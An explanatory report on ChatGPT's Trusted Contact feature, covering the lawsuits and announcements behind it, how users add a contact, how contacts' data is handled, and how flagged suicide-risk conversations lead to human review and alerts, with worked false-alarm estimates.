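# ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: how it is set up and how it sends alerts

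## Why OpenAI built an alert to a chosen person, August 2025 to May 2026

Trusted Contact is an optional safety feature in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the role to become the contact. Software scans the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of suicide. When it flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained people then assess the situation. If they find a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short alert with the general reason and a request to check in, but no part of the chat.

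OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. Most of what is publicly known about how it works comes from OpenAI, chiefly from the launch post, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. On the help page, OpenAI states that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. A reader in crisis in the United States can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The Find A Helpline directory lists local services in other countries. Anyone in immediate danger should call the local emergency number.

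### Help that stayed inside the conversation

Before Trusted Contact, ChatGPT responded to adults who talked of suicide only within the conversation. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI posted on 26 August 2025, describes that response. According to the post, OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, blocked replies that went against this training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. If someone expressed suicidal intent, ChatGPT referred them to professional help: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. It also suggested breaks during very long sessions.

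OpenAI admitted in the same post that these safeguards could fail. They worked best in short exchanges, and parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifiers also sometimes rated text as less serious than it was and didn't block it.

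Even a faultless version would have depended on the user to call the number. The helplines could not contact the user first. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company does not share conversations with them, and their counsellors cannot see anyone's ChatGPT account. Family and friends learned of the danger only if the user told them.

OpenAI already sent conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. A small team read them and could ban the account, or refer the case to the police if it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI described no similar review for self-harm, and it did not refer those cases to the police, citing respect for people's privacy. It also did not alert the relatives of users who talked about suicide.

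*OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) cited the case of a 29-year-old woman whose death her mother had written about. According to the article, ChatGPT had not encouraged the woman to end her life, but it had also told nobody that she was in danger, which a human therapist would have had to do.

### 26 August 2025: a lawsuit and two ideas

On the day of that August post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and they held ChatGPT responsible. Arshad (2025) reported in Fortune that they claimed the chatbot had kept him from reaching out to close family and friends. They argued in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that parents "had no visibility into their children's conversations". They asked the court to order changes including mandatory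 reporting to parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Maria Raine told NBC News that ChatGPT knew her son was suicidal and that "it doesn't do anything", a remark repeated in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The court has to decide the cause, but OpenAI's figure helps the parents' case as much as its own on the narrower question of who knew about his distress. If ChatGPT did urge him to get help that often, it told only him, because the product had no way to contact anyone else. eWeek pointed out at the time that alerting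 others would have a drawback, because trained moderators would have to look through private chats for signs of distress.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted that the lawsuit and OpenAI's post appeared on the same Tuesday. In a passage on "trusted contacts", OpenAI floated two ideas. The first would let users message or call saved emergency contacts, friends or relatives with one click, with suggested wording to make starting the conversation less daunting. Under the second, users might opt in to let ChatGPT reach out to a designated contact on their behalf "in severe cases".

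With the shortcut, a person in distress still has to choose, at that moment, to tell someone. With the standing permission, the person chooses earlier, presumably in a calmer state, and the message can go out even if he or she would not send it on the day. The shortcut protects privacy better, but the standing permission also covers people who read the helpline number and do nothing.

The finished feature uses both ideas in sequence. ChatGPT first warns the user, encourages them to get in touch with the contact and offers conversation starters, which are the suggested wording from the first idea. Human reviewers then look at the case, and if they see a serious concern, the contact receives an alert, which is the second idea. The one-click message to the contact was dropped. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention it, and one-click access went to the helplines instead.

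In August 2025, OpenAI also considered letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with a parent's oversight. Trusted Contact launched for adults only, and OpenAI had already built a different feature for teenagers.

### The 120-day plan

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, previewed the company's next 120 days of work. It repeated four focus areas from the week before: help for more kinds of crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, connections to trusted contacts, and stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI promised "a focused effort" to launch as many of the improvements as possible within the year.

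OpenAI gave details for only some of the four. It said parental controls would arrive within a month. It would also soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety guidelines more consistently. For trusted contacts, it gave only the heading. Protections for teenagers came first, although two of the three cases Axios mentioned alongside the plan involved adults, the 29-year-old woman and a 56-year-old man.

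The 120 days ended on 31 December 2025 without an alert for adults. OpenAI released one 127 days later, so the work took about twice as long as the period it had previewed. The company had written that some parts would take more time and that work would continue past the period, so the delay did not quite break a promise. It is still relevant to any account of why OpenAI built the alert.

### Notices to parents as the working model

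OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, including the first ChatGPT system for telling a third person about a user's distress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or guardian can invite a teenager to connect accounts, or the teenager can invite the parent, and the accounts are linked once the other accepts. Software then looks for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and if it finds any, a small team of specially trained people reviews them. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

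Trusted Contact works like the parental alert. Software flags a conversation, people check it, and OpenAI sends a short message without the transcript. OpenAI says in its launch post that the adult feature builds on the parental one. The table compares the two as OpenAI now describes them on its Trusted Contact help page and in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Parental safety notifications | Trusted Contact |
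|---|---|---|
| Whose conversations | A teenager's, from age 13 | An adult's, from age 18 (19 in South Korea) |
| Who makes the link | Parent or teenager invites, the other accepts | User invites, contact accepts |
| Who gets the message | The one linked parent or guardian | The one adult whom the user chose |
| Possible triggers | Serious self-harm concern; signs of disordered eating; loss of the account over conversations about violence | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
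| Who reviews | Specially trained reviewers (the process may differ for lost accounts) | Trained reviewers |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern, with no chat text | That suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, with no chat text |
| Who can end it | Either side; the parent hears if the teenager does so | Either side |

OpenAI added notices about violence to its parental controls in July 2026, according to an update at the top of *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of the feature's launch post. Trusted Contact still sends alerts only about suicide.

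Trusted Contact differs from parental controls in some ways because an adult has the right to decide. A linked parent can set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT or switch off features such as voice and image generation, but a contact has no power over the user's account. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT tells an adult user that the contact may be notified. OpenAI's guidance for parents mentions no such warning for the teenager. OpenAI also said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), a post of 16 September, that it might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it could not reach a teenager's parent. For adults, the last step it describes is the alert to the contact.

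In September, OpenAI also told parents that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but that it thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That judgement is easier to defend for a child than for an adult, whose contact might be a colleague or a former partner. The law also does not place an adult's private life in anyone else's care. An adult version therefore needed consent at the start, and OpenAI made that a requirement.

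### The adults whom parental controls could not reach

On 6 November 2025, within six weeks of that launch, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* gives their ages as 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental notices stop at 18, so they could have covered only the youngest.

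One of the seven lawsuits came from the parents of Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old. They asked for an order that would, among other things, require reporting to a user's emergency contacts whenever the user expresses suicidal thoughts (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, *Parents say ChatGPT encouraged son to kill himself*, CNN, 2025). This is the closest thing in the litigation to Trusted Contact, though OpenAI's version is optional and sends an alert only after reviewers find a serious concern.

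As the suits multiplied, a judge in San Francisco granted a request on 3 February 2026 to coordinate them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers twelve cases. OpenAI filed a brief in support of coordination, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Under coordination, one court handles the shared pretrial questions, chiefly whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in these cases, was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. More suits have followed since the feature's launch, including separate suits from eight state attorneys general in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

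### The announcement of February 2026

OpenAI confirmed the adult feature in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), 24 days after the court's order. In one sentence, the company said it would "soon" introduce a trusted contact feature that would let adult users choose someone to be notified when the user might need additional support. Under a later heading about litigation, OpenAI "separately" reported that the court had coordinated the mental health cases and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new ones.

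That short sentence left most of the design unexplained. In early March, Futurism, a technology news site that had covered several of the cases, asked whether the system would send a message only when a user declared an intention to commit suicide or hurt someone else, or also when it detected less explicit signs, such as mania, delusional beliefs or psychosis. Futurism also asked what OpenAI would do if its monitoring suggested a crisis and the user had not named a contact.

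Futurism argued that some users tell ChatGPT about suicidal or delusional thoughts expressly because they do not want another person to know, and that these users are unlikely to volunteer a friend's email address. Users would also need to know beforehand that long use of a chatbot might pose some risk to their mental health, and OpenAI did not tell new users this. Futurism still called the plan a positive step and thought the feature could be useful to people with a diagnosed illness who understood that risk.

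The launch partly addressed this. OpenAI kept the trigger narrow. The launch post mentions self-harm and the help page now mentions suicide, but neither includes delusion or psychosis alone. That leaves out some of the people who have sued, since the Tech Justice Law Project describes several of its clients as survivors of delusional disorders whose harms included involuntary commitment and debt. According to the launch post, users who don't name a contact still have the same safeguards as everyone else, including the helplines. No opt-in design can resolve the objection about people who want no one to know.

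### The launch and the experts behind it

When OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, it presented the feature as another layer of support alongside localized helplines, for anyone over 18. Its main argument was the value of social connection, which it called one of the most important protective factors against suicide. It also named three sources of advice.

The largest was its Global Physicians Network, which it said had more than 260 licensed doctors in 60 countries. Not all of them work on mental health. In September 2025, the company said that just over 90 doctors in the network, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, had contributed to research on how its models should behave in conversations about mental health.

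In October 2025, OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of outside researchers who study subjects such as young people's media use, digital treatments for depression, and child development. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) lists eight members and cites the news site Ars Technica's observation that none was a specialist in suicide prevention. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members. The council advises OpenAI, which says it remains responsible for the decisions.

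The third was the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, argued in a statement for the launch post that identifying a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out when it matters, provided that people keep their choice and autonomy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced joint work on young people and mentioned a meeting that the two organisations had hosted together earlier in the year.

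It is hard to tell how much these advisers shaped Trusted Contact. OpenAI said that individual council members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents, and that their comments affected the tone of the messages. For the adult feature, it says only that it had guidance from clinicians, researchers and specialist organisations, and it attributes no particular choice to any of them. The launch post also quotes praise from Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on the council. Her statement and Evans's are informed opinions from people the company consulted, given before there was any record of how the feature worked in practice. Research is still needed to establish whether involving a chosen person prevents suicide.

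### Legal pressure or planned work

The timing suggests that OpenAI may have acted because families sued. It first publicly mentioned trusted contacts on the day of the Raine lawsuit, as Kuznia and colleagues also noted. The February announcement appeared in the same post as news of the coordinated cases. Between those dates, the Raines and the Shamblins asked courts to require reporting to parents and to emergency contacts, and OpenAI later offered limited, voluntary versions of both. Futurism called the company's efforts "reactive, not proactive".

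OpenAI gives a different account. Its August post said that it had written about users in distress a few weeks earlier and "had planned to share more after our next major update", but that recent cases persuaded it to do so sooner. By the company's account, some of the work was older than the lawsuit. It had been training models on self-harm since early 2023, was already working with more than 90 physicians, and had begun to convene its expert council earlier in 2025. The order of events also gives OpenAI's account some support. The company had publicly raised the idea of an opt-in message to a designated contact ten weeks before the Shamblins sued and five months before the court coordinated the cases. If OpenAI had only wanted something to show a judge, it could have released a simpler version well before May 2026.

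The readings are partly compatible. OpenAI itself said that events hurried it into speaking in August, although it wrote of "heartbreaking cases" and not of lawsuits. The planned-work reading lacks any evidence that OpenAI was planning a message to a chosen person before 26 August. The earlier efforts that OpenAI lists all concern what the model says to the user or who advises the company. OpenAI may have had such a plan without disclosing it. It doesn't say in these posts when it began work on the adult feature. The court cases might eventually reveal the date, because the plaintiffs' lawyers said in their petition for coordination that they expected to go through terabytes of electronic records.

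## Adding a contact and the one-week invitation

To turn on Trusted Contact, a user fills in a short form in the ChatGPT settings, and the person they name has one week to accept an invitation. ChatGPT can't alert anyone until that person accepts. OpenAI explains the rules on four help pages and has changed some of the wording since first posting them.

### Who can take part

A user must be at least 18 and have a personal ChatGPT account. The contact must also be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. OpenAI attaches its footnote about South Korea to the user's minimum age too, but the footnote mentions only contacts. OpenAI says the feature is available "in most countries and territories", but its help page doesn't name the exceptions.

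Trusted Contact is not available in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the shared workspaces that companies and universities run for their staff and students. A student whose only account comes from a university therefore cannot name a contact. Someone who has named one on a personal account should not expect a conversation in an employer's workspace to trigger an alert.

Each account can have only one contact, so if that person is asleep or on a flight when an alert arrives, ChatGPT can't alert anyone else. OpenAI warns that a contact may not always be available and tells users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety.

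OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* says the contact does not need a ChatGPT account. The user has to confirm the person's age before adding them. OpenAI may reject someone or remove them later because of their age, among other reasons, but it doesn't explain how it would learn the age of a person who has no account.

### Choosing someone and asking first

OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to pick someone they know well and have an ongoing relationship with, such as a relative or close friend. The contact should be someone the user can be honest with, who is likely to respond with care, and who is fairly easy to reach and able to check in. The form doesn't verify any of this, so a user could name a new colleague or a partner in a relationship that is about to end.

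Choosing a good contact may be hardest for the people who most need one. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. She added that a chatbot cannot replicate the process of choosing contacts with a trained mental health provider. A clinician can ask about the particular friend or relative a patient has in mind, while OpenAI's written advice on choosing a contact is general.

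OpenAI recommends talking to the person before adding them and suggests wording for the conversation. In one example, the user says that it is difficult to ask for help directly during a hard time and asks whether the person would feel comfortable in the role. In another, the user explains that a message from ChatGPT would mean "I could use a check-in." The two can also agree on practical matters, such as whether the user would prefer a phone call.

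Other examples cover conversations about the user's mental health, ideally held in private. The user might ask the other person just to listen or to help think through next steps, and can say they aren't ready to share everything at once. OpenAI says this guidance is based on advice from outside experts, but it doesn't name them.

Asking the person first also has practical advantages. Someone who gets an unexpected message from a technology company about a friend's safety might think it is a scam or that the friend is in danger that day. A person who is travelling or rarely checks email might miss the one-week deadline. If the person declines because they don't understand the request, the user cannot invite them again.

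### Filling in the form

OpenAI gives these steps for adding a contact:

1. Open Settings and go to Trusted contact.
2. Select Add contact.
3. Enter the person's name and email address and, if possible, a phone number.
4. Tick the consent box.
5. Select Save changes.

The user must give the contact's email address, so someone who knows only a friend's mobile number cannot complete the form. The phone number is optional, though OpenAI strongly recommends adding it. OpenAI's wording can give the impression that either is enough, because it lists email, text message and WhatsApp side by side as ways of reaching a contact, and writes in its privacy notice that it may receive a contact's "email address, and/or phone number".

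If a contact has no ChatGPT account and the user has entered only an email address, ChatGPT can send the invitation and any later alert only by email, and a spam filter could block either one. If the user also enters a phone number, ChatGPT can use text messages or WhatsApp as well.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, tried the setup for NPR. She found the steps "quite simple" and most of the wording easy to follow, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. Although this is only one expert's impression, it supports setting the feature up well before a crisis, as does the one-week invitation.

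A later version of OpenAI's main help page adds that users can ask ChatGPT to check their contact's status or explain how to manage a contact. The earlier version pointed users only to Settings, where they still make any changes themselves. The feature was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026, when OpenAI told NPR that it was working on adding it.

### What the invitation reveals

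ChatGPT may send the invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app message, or by more than one of these. The choice depends on the details the user entered and whether the recipient has a ChatGPT account. The recipient reads an explanation of the role, then selects Accept or Decline. Recipients who get a text or WhatsApp message first follow a link to an information page.

The invitation also identifies the user so that the recipient can get in touch. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* listed the user's name and email address as the details included. The page now says "email address or phone number", while OpenAI's main help page still mentions only the email address. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which may be meant for users who signed up with a phone number.

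Even a recipient who declines the invitation learns that the user has a ChatGPT account, probably which address or number goes with it, and that the user has thought about who should hear from ChatGPT in a crisis. A recipient who wasn't expecting the invitation may wrongly take it as a sign that the user is in danger, since they may not realise that anyone eligible can set up the feature in advance.

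### How an invitation can end

OpenAI records whether an invitation was accepted, declined, expired, withdrawn or removed. It can also find that the person is ineligible. The table combines what OpenAI says about each case on its help pages, including *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

| Outcome | Message to the user | Message to the other person | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
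| Accepted | OpenAI describes none, but the user can ask ChatGPT for the status | OpenAI describes none | The feature becomes active |
| Declined | The person is unable to be the contact at this time | OpenAI describes none | The user can invite someone else, but not the same person |
| Expired after one week | The person is unable to be the contact at this time | OpenAI describes none | The user can choose someone else |
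| Ineligible | ChatGPT could not confirm the person | A removal notice, in some cases | The user can choose someone else |
| Withdrawn | OpenAI describes none | OpenAI describes none | The invitation presumably ends before the person answers |
| Removed by the user | The user confirms the removal on screen | A brief notice of removal | The account has no contact |
| Contact leaves | The person is unable to be the contact at this time | OpenAI describes none | Removal takes up to one week |

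The user gets the same message whether the other person refused, forgot to answer or later left the role. According to OpenAI, the message says this can happen for different reasons and encourages the user to choose someone else. Using one message for all three cases makes it easier to say no to a friend who may be fragile, and it may spare the user an explicit rejection.

The protection is only partial, because the ban on repeat invitations applies to people who have declined. A user who tries and fails to add the same friend again could guess that the friend declined, although age might also be the reason. OpenAI mentions no ban after an invitation has expired. Someone who can't take on the role this month but might later would therefore do better to let the invitation expire, ideally after telling the user.

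Contacts whom OpenAI or the user removes may also have to guess why. OpenAI tells people who get a removal notice that they may have been too young or that the user may have removed them, which suggests the notice itself doesn't give the reason.

### Leaving the role

Users can remove a contact in Settings, under Trusted contact, by selecting Remove and confirming. A contact who has already accepted has no such button and must write to OpenAI Support, giving the email address or phone number where they received the invitation. OpenAI says the removal can take up to a week.

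OpenAI said in its launch post that contacts could remove themselves "at any time" through the help center. They can ask at any time, but the removal is not immediate, and OpenAI doesn't say whether an alert could still reach them while they wait. A contact who wants to leave should probably assume that it could. If they tell the user, the user can remove them in Settings without waiting for Support.

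A contact may stop feeling able to help several days before the user learns that the role is vacant. OpenAI suggests that contacts who leave tell the user if they feel comfortable doing so, but does not require this.

### Correcting a phone number: an example

OpenAI instructs users who want to change a contact's details to remove the person and add them again, which starts another one-week invitation. At launch, OpenAI said users could "edit" their contact.

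Suppose Maya named her brother Tom as her contact in June, and he accepted. He has since changed his phone number, so on a Monday in September she selects Remove and confirms. ChatGPT sends Tom a brief notice that he is no longer her contact. She then enters his details again with the new number and saves them, and ChatGPT sends him a new invitation.

Maya has had no trusted contact since she removed Tom. His acceptance in June does not carry over, even though his email address is the same, and the feature becomes active again only when he accepts the new invitation. If she talks to ChatGPT about suicide on Wednesday and he has not yet answered, ChatGPT can still direct her to a helpline, but it cannot alert him.

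If Tom accepts on Thursday, alerts become possible from then on. OpenAI doesn't say whether Wednesday's conversation could still lead to one.

If Tom does nothing, the invitation expires the following Monday. ChatGPT tells Maya that he is unable to be her contact and encourages her to choose someone else. The arrangement from June does not resume, so she has no contact until someone accepts a new invitation. She can presumably invite Tom again, though she couldn't if he had selected Decline, perhaps because he thought the second invitation was a mistake.

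Maya could avoid the gap by leaving the old number in place, since an alert might still reach Tom by email. But phone companies reassign old numbers, so an alert sent to this one could tell a stranger that she had discussed suicide. It is safer to correct the number at a calm time and call Tom first, so that he expects both messages and accepts the same day.

The same gap opens when a user replaces one contact with another, because an account can have only one. The gap would be shorter if OpenAI kept the old details active until the contact accepted the new invitation, at least where only a phone number had changed. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose a full restart, but it is possibly because a new number or address might belong to somebody else, and a new acceptance gives some assurance that it belongs to the right person.

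### Data on a contact who never signed up

When a user fills in the form, OpenAI receives the contact's name and email address, and their phone number if the user adds it, even if the contact has never used OpenAI's products. OpenAI then records the outcome of the invitation. It says it uses this information only to run the feature, which includes sending invitations and alerts and keeping the system secure.

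Another optional feature lets users find people they know by uploading the phone numbers in their address books. It collects less information about those people than Trusted Contact does. According to OpenAI (2026), the company receives no names or email addresses through this feature and stores the numbers in coded form. Trusted Contact probably could not work this way, because ChatGPT needs a readable address to send an alert.

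OpenAI may share a contact's information with its affiliates and service providers, and with authorities or others where the law requires it or where this is necessary to protect rights, safety or security. The data may go to the United States. OpenAI keeps the data for as long as it needs them to run the feature, and sometimes longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons, but it gives no specific period. It refers readers to its privacy policy for more on retention, but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, sets no period for contacts either. That policy mentions alerts to parents of teenagers but not Trusted Contact by name.

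The consent box on the form is for the user. For the contact's data, OpenAI's legal basis is "legitimate interests" rather than the contact's consent. This ground in European data protection law allows a company to use personal data without permission if the person's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. OpenAI describes its interests as providing safety features and protecting the life, health and safety of users and others. In exceptional cases, where someone's life or physical safety is under serious or imminent threat, it may also rely on "vital interests", which covers processing needed to protect a life.

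Consent would be an awkward legal basis here, since OpenAI has the person's details before it can ask them anything. Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a company that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person what it holds, why, on what legal basis and where it came from. If the company uses the data to contact them, it must provide this information by the first message at the latest, which for a new contact is the invitation. OpenAI says the invitation explains the feature and the role, but it doesn't say whether the privacy notice on its help pages comes with it.

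A person can object by declining the invitation or, after accepting, by asking Support to remove them. OpenAI's instructions for declining don't ask for a reason. The general procedure in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* is more complicated. People must give grounds that relate to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling legitimate reasons to continue or needs the data for certain legal claims.

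Europeans who want more than removal can ask OpenAI to send them a copy of their data, correct it or delete it, through its online privacy portal or by email. They can also write to OpenAI's data protection officer or complain to their national regulator. The company legally responsible is OpenAI Ireland Limited for people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC for everyone else, including people in Britain.

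If someone declines an invitation and later asks OpenAI to erase all their data, the same user might be able to invite them again. OpenAI presumably has to keep a record of the refusal to block repeat invitations, and it doesn't say what happens to that block after an erasure request.

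## How a conversation is flagged

Once a contact has accepted, a flag from ChatGPT's automated monitoring sets off the warning and the human review, and can lead to an alert. Reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so if it misses a person in danger, nobody checks on them. If the software is too sensitive, a worried friend may call someone who was only writing a novel.

### Talk of suicide that isn't a warning sign

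ChatGPT users bring up suicide for many reasons. A novelist may be writing a character's death, a student may need figures for an essay, and a widow may want to talk about how her husband died. Others may make a dark joke after a bad day at work or feel low for an evening. Ideally, the monitoring flags users who have begun to plan suicide and none of these others. It can't exempt all fiction or grief, though, because a user could put their own plans into a story, and a bereaved person may also be at risk.

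For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026), Bloom, Treves and colleagues recorded what teenagers typed on their phones. Trained staff then sorted 8,247 entries that matched a list of suicide-related terms. Only 53% were related to suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and 14.5% were genuine statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rest included worries about friends, insults, film plots and assurances that the writer was safe. Teenagers used the same abbreviation for killing themselves when they were serious and when they were exaggerating about something minor, such as missing a bus.

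The staff found it hard to judge intent without more context, even when a statement was clearly serious. Adults talking to a chatbot probably joke less than teenagers texting friends, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT. But software that looks only for certain words would have the same problem.

It would also miss people who avoid those words. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and described a user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, the app's safety classifier was not triggered, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. ChatGPT could likewise respond well to someone in danger while the separate monitoring flags nothing.

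### "Self-harm" at launch, "suicide" on the help pages

In its launch post, OpenAI described the trigger as signs that someone might be discussing self-harm "in a way that indicates a serious safety concern". The main help page has the same phrase, but with "suicide" instead of "self-harm". The page for contacts also uses "suicide".

The two words differ in meaning because some people injure themselves without wanting to die, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury. A user who described such an injury might set off an alert under the launch wording, but under the help-page wording the conversation would count only if suicide also came up. Someone who wants a friend to hear about a relapse into self-injury needs to know which wording applies.

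OpenAI has not explained the difference. It may have narrowed the trigger after launch, or it may have used "self-harm" as a general term that includes suicide. OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies use to screen text, gives some support to the second reading. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports that the tool scores material about suicide and self-harm under three headings, all of which use the term "self-harm". But a parental alert quoted in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions "suicide or self-harm", so OpenAI does name both when it wants to cover both. Because OpenAI has revised the help pages since launch, users should probably assume that only talk of suicide counts.

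"Serious safety concern" is even less clear. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user must mention a plan or a recent attempt, or whether weeks of hopelessness would be enough. Clinicians separate these cases because they call for different responses. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The lowest level covers mentions of suicide with no sign of personal risk. The next is passive thoughts of death, followed by active thoughts with signs such as access to means. The highest level is an attempt or immediate danger, which is an emergency, while passive thoughts usually call for a conversation, a safety plan and follow-up.

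### The estimate of 0.15% a week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of risk, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and analysed real ChatGPT traffic. It gave no sample size or margin of error, called the analysis "initial" and warned that the estimates might change materially.

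The caution is justified, because a small measurement error can distort such a low figure. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one user in a thousand, and the company did not correct for this, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. The figure would be too low if the method missed people who expressed their intent indirectly.

OpenAI reported in the same post that its experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. The newer GPT-5 model's score of 91% on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide measures how often its replies met OpenAI's standards. Neither figure measures how well the experts recognise suicide risk or how often the monitoring spots a user in danger.

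News reports usually turn the 0.15% into a number of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI had earlier given the BBC a figure of more than a million out of 800 million, which Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* repeated. According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT had a claimed one billion weekly users by September 2026, for which the same rate would give 1.5 million. These totals rise because ChatGPT has more users, and they don't show that a larger share of users is in danger. Most of these people could not set off an alert unless they had added a contact who accepted.

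### How a rare event produces false alarms

When few people are at risk, even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. In a footnote to its October post, OpenAI compared this to screening for a rare disease, where a very good test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An invented example shows how this could affect Trusted Contact. Suppose a million users have a contact, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at serious risk in a given week. The detector correctly flags 1,350 of those at risk (90%) and misses 150. It also wrongly flags a small share of the other 998,500 users. Reviewers then approve 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody gets more than one flag.

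| | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the others | Detector wrongly flags 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False flags | About 999 | About 9,985 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 12% |
| Correct alerts after review | About 1,283 | About 1,283 |
| False alerts after review | About 100 | About 999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 93% | 56% |

In the second column, the detector correctly leaves 99% of the people who are not at risk unflagged, but 44% of the alerts still go to the contacts of people who are not in serious danger. Reviewers assess more than 11,000 conversations that week, compared with about 2,350 in the first column.

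Whenever ChatGPT flags a conversation for review, it warns the user that it might notify their contact. Nearly 10,000 people who were not at serious risk would therefore see this warning. Reviewers would stop most of the alerts to these people's contacts, but only after the users had seen the warning.

Human review doesn't find the 150 people the detector missed. It adds about 68 missed cases, because reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the correct flags. OpenAI could find more people at risk by making the detector more sensitive, but this would usually cause more false alarms.

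The assumption that 0.15% of these users are at risk may also be wrong. People who have been through a crisis have more reason to name a contact, so the true share could be higher, and a larger share of the alerts would then be correct. It could also be lower, since explicit talk of suicide does not always mean serious danger. If 150 of the million users were at risk, only 56% of the better detector's alerts would be correct.

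### Error rates in real tests

Judging by the Ash study, it is realistic to assume that 1% of conversations involve risk. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000 real ones, and clinicians checked each one without seeing how the software had classified it. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. A language model that the researchers used to assess the conversations had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. It wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the conversations without risk, and only 54.5% of its flags were correct.

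About 1% of those conversations involved risk, as might be expected in a mental health app. If the judge made errors at the same rate in a group where only 0.15% were at risk, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

At first, the researchers ran the judge four times on each conversation and sent clinicians any that it flagged at least once but the app's own classifier had missed. In a batch of 10,000, the clinicians had 276 conversations to read, and 231 of them contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The team could not keep up with so many false flags, so it required three flags out of four for the next batch. The clinicians then had 68 conversations to read, 33 of which contained no such content.

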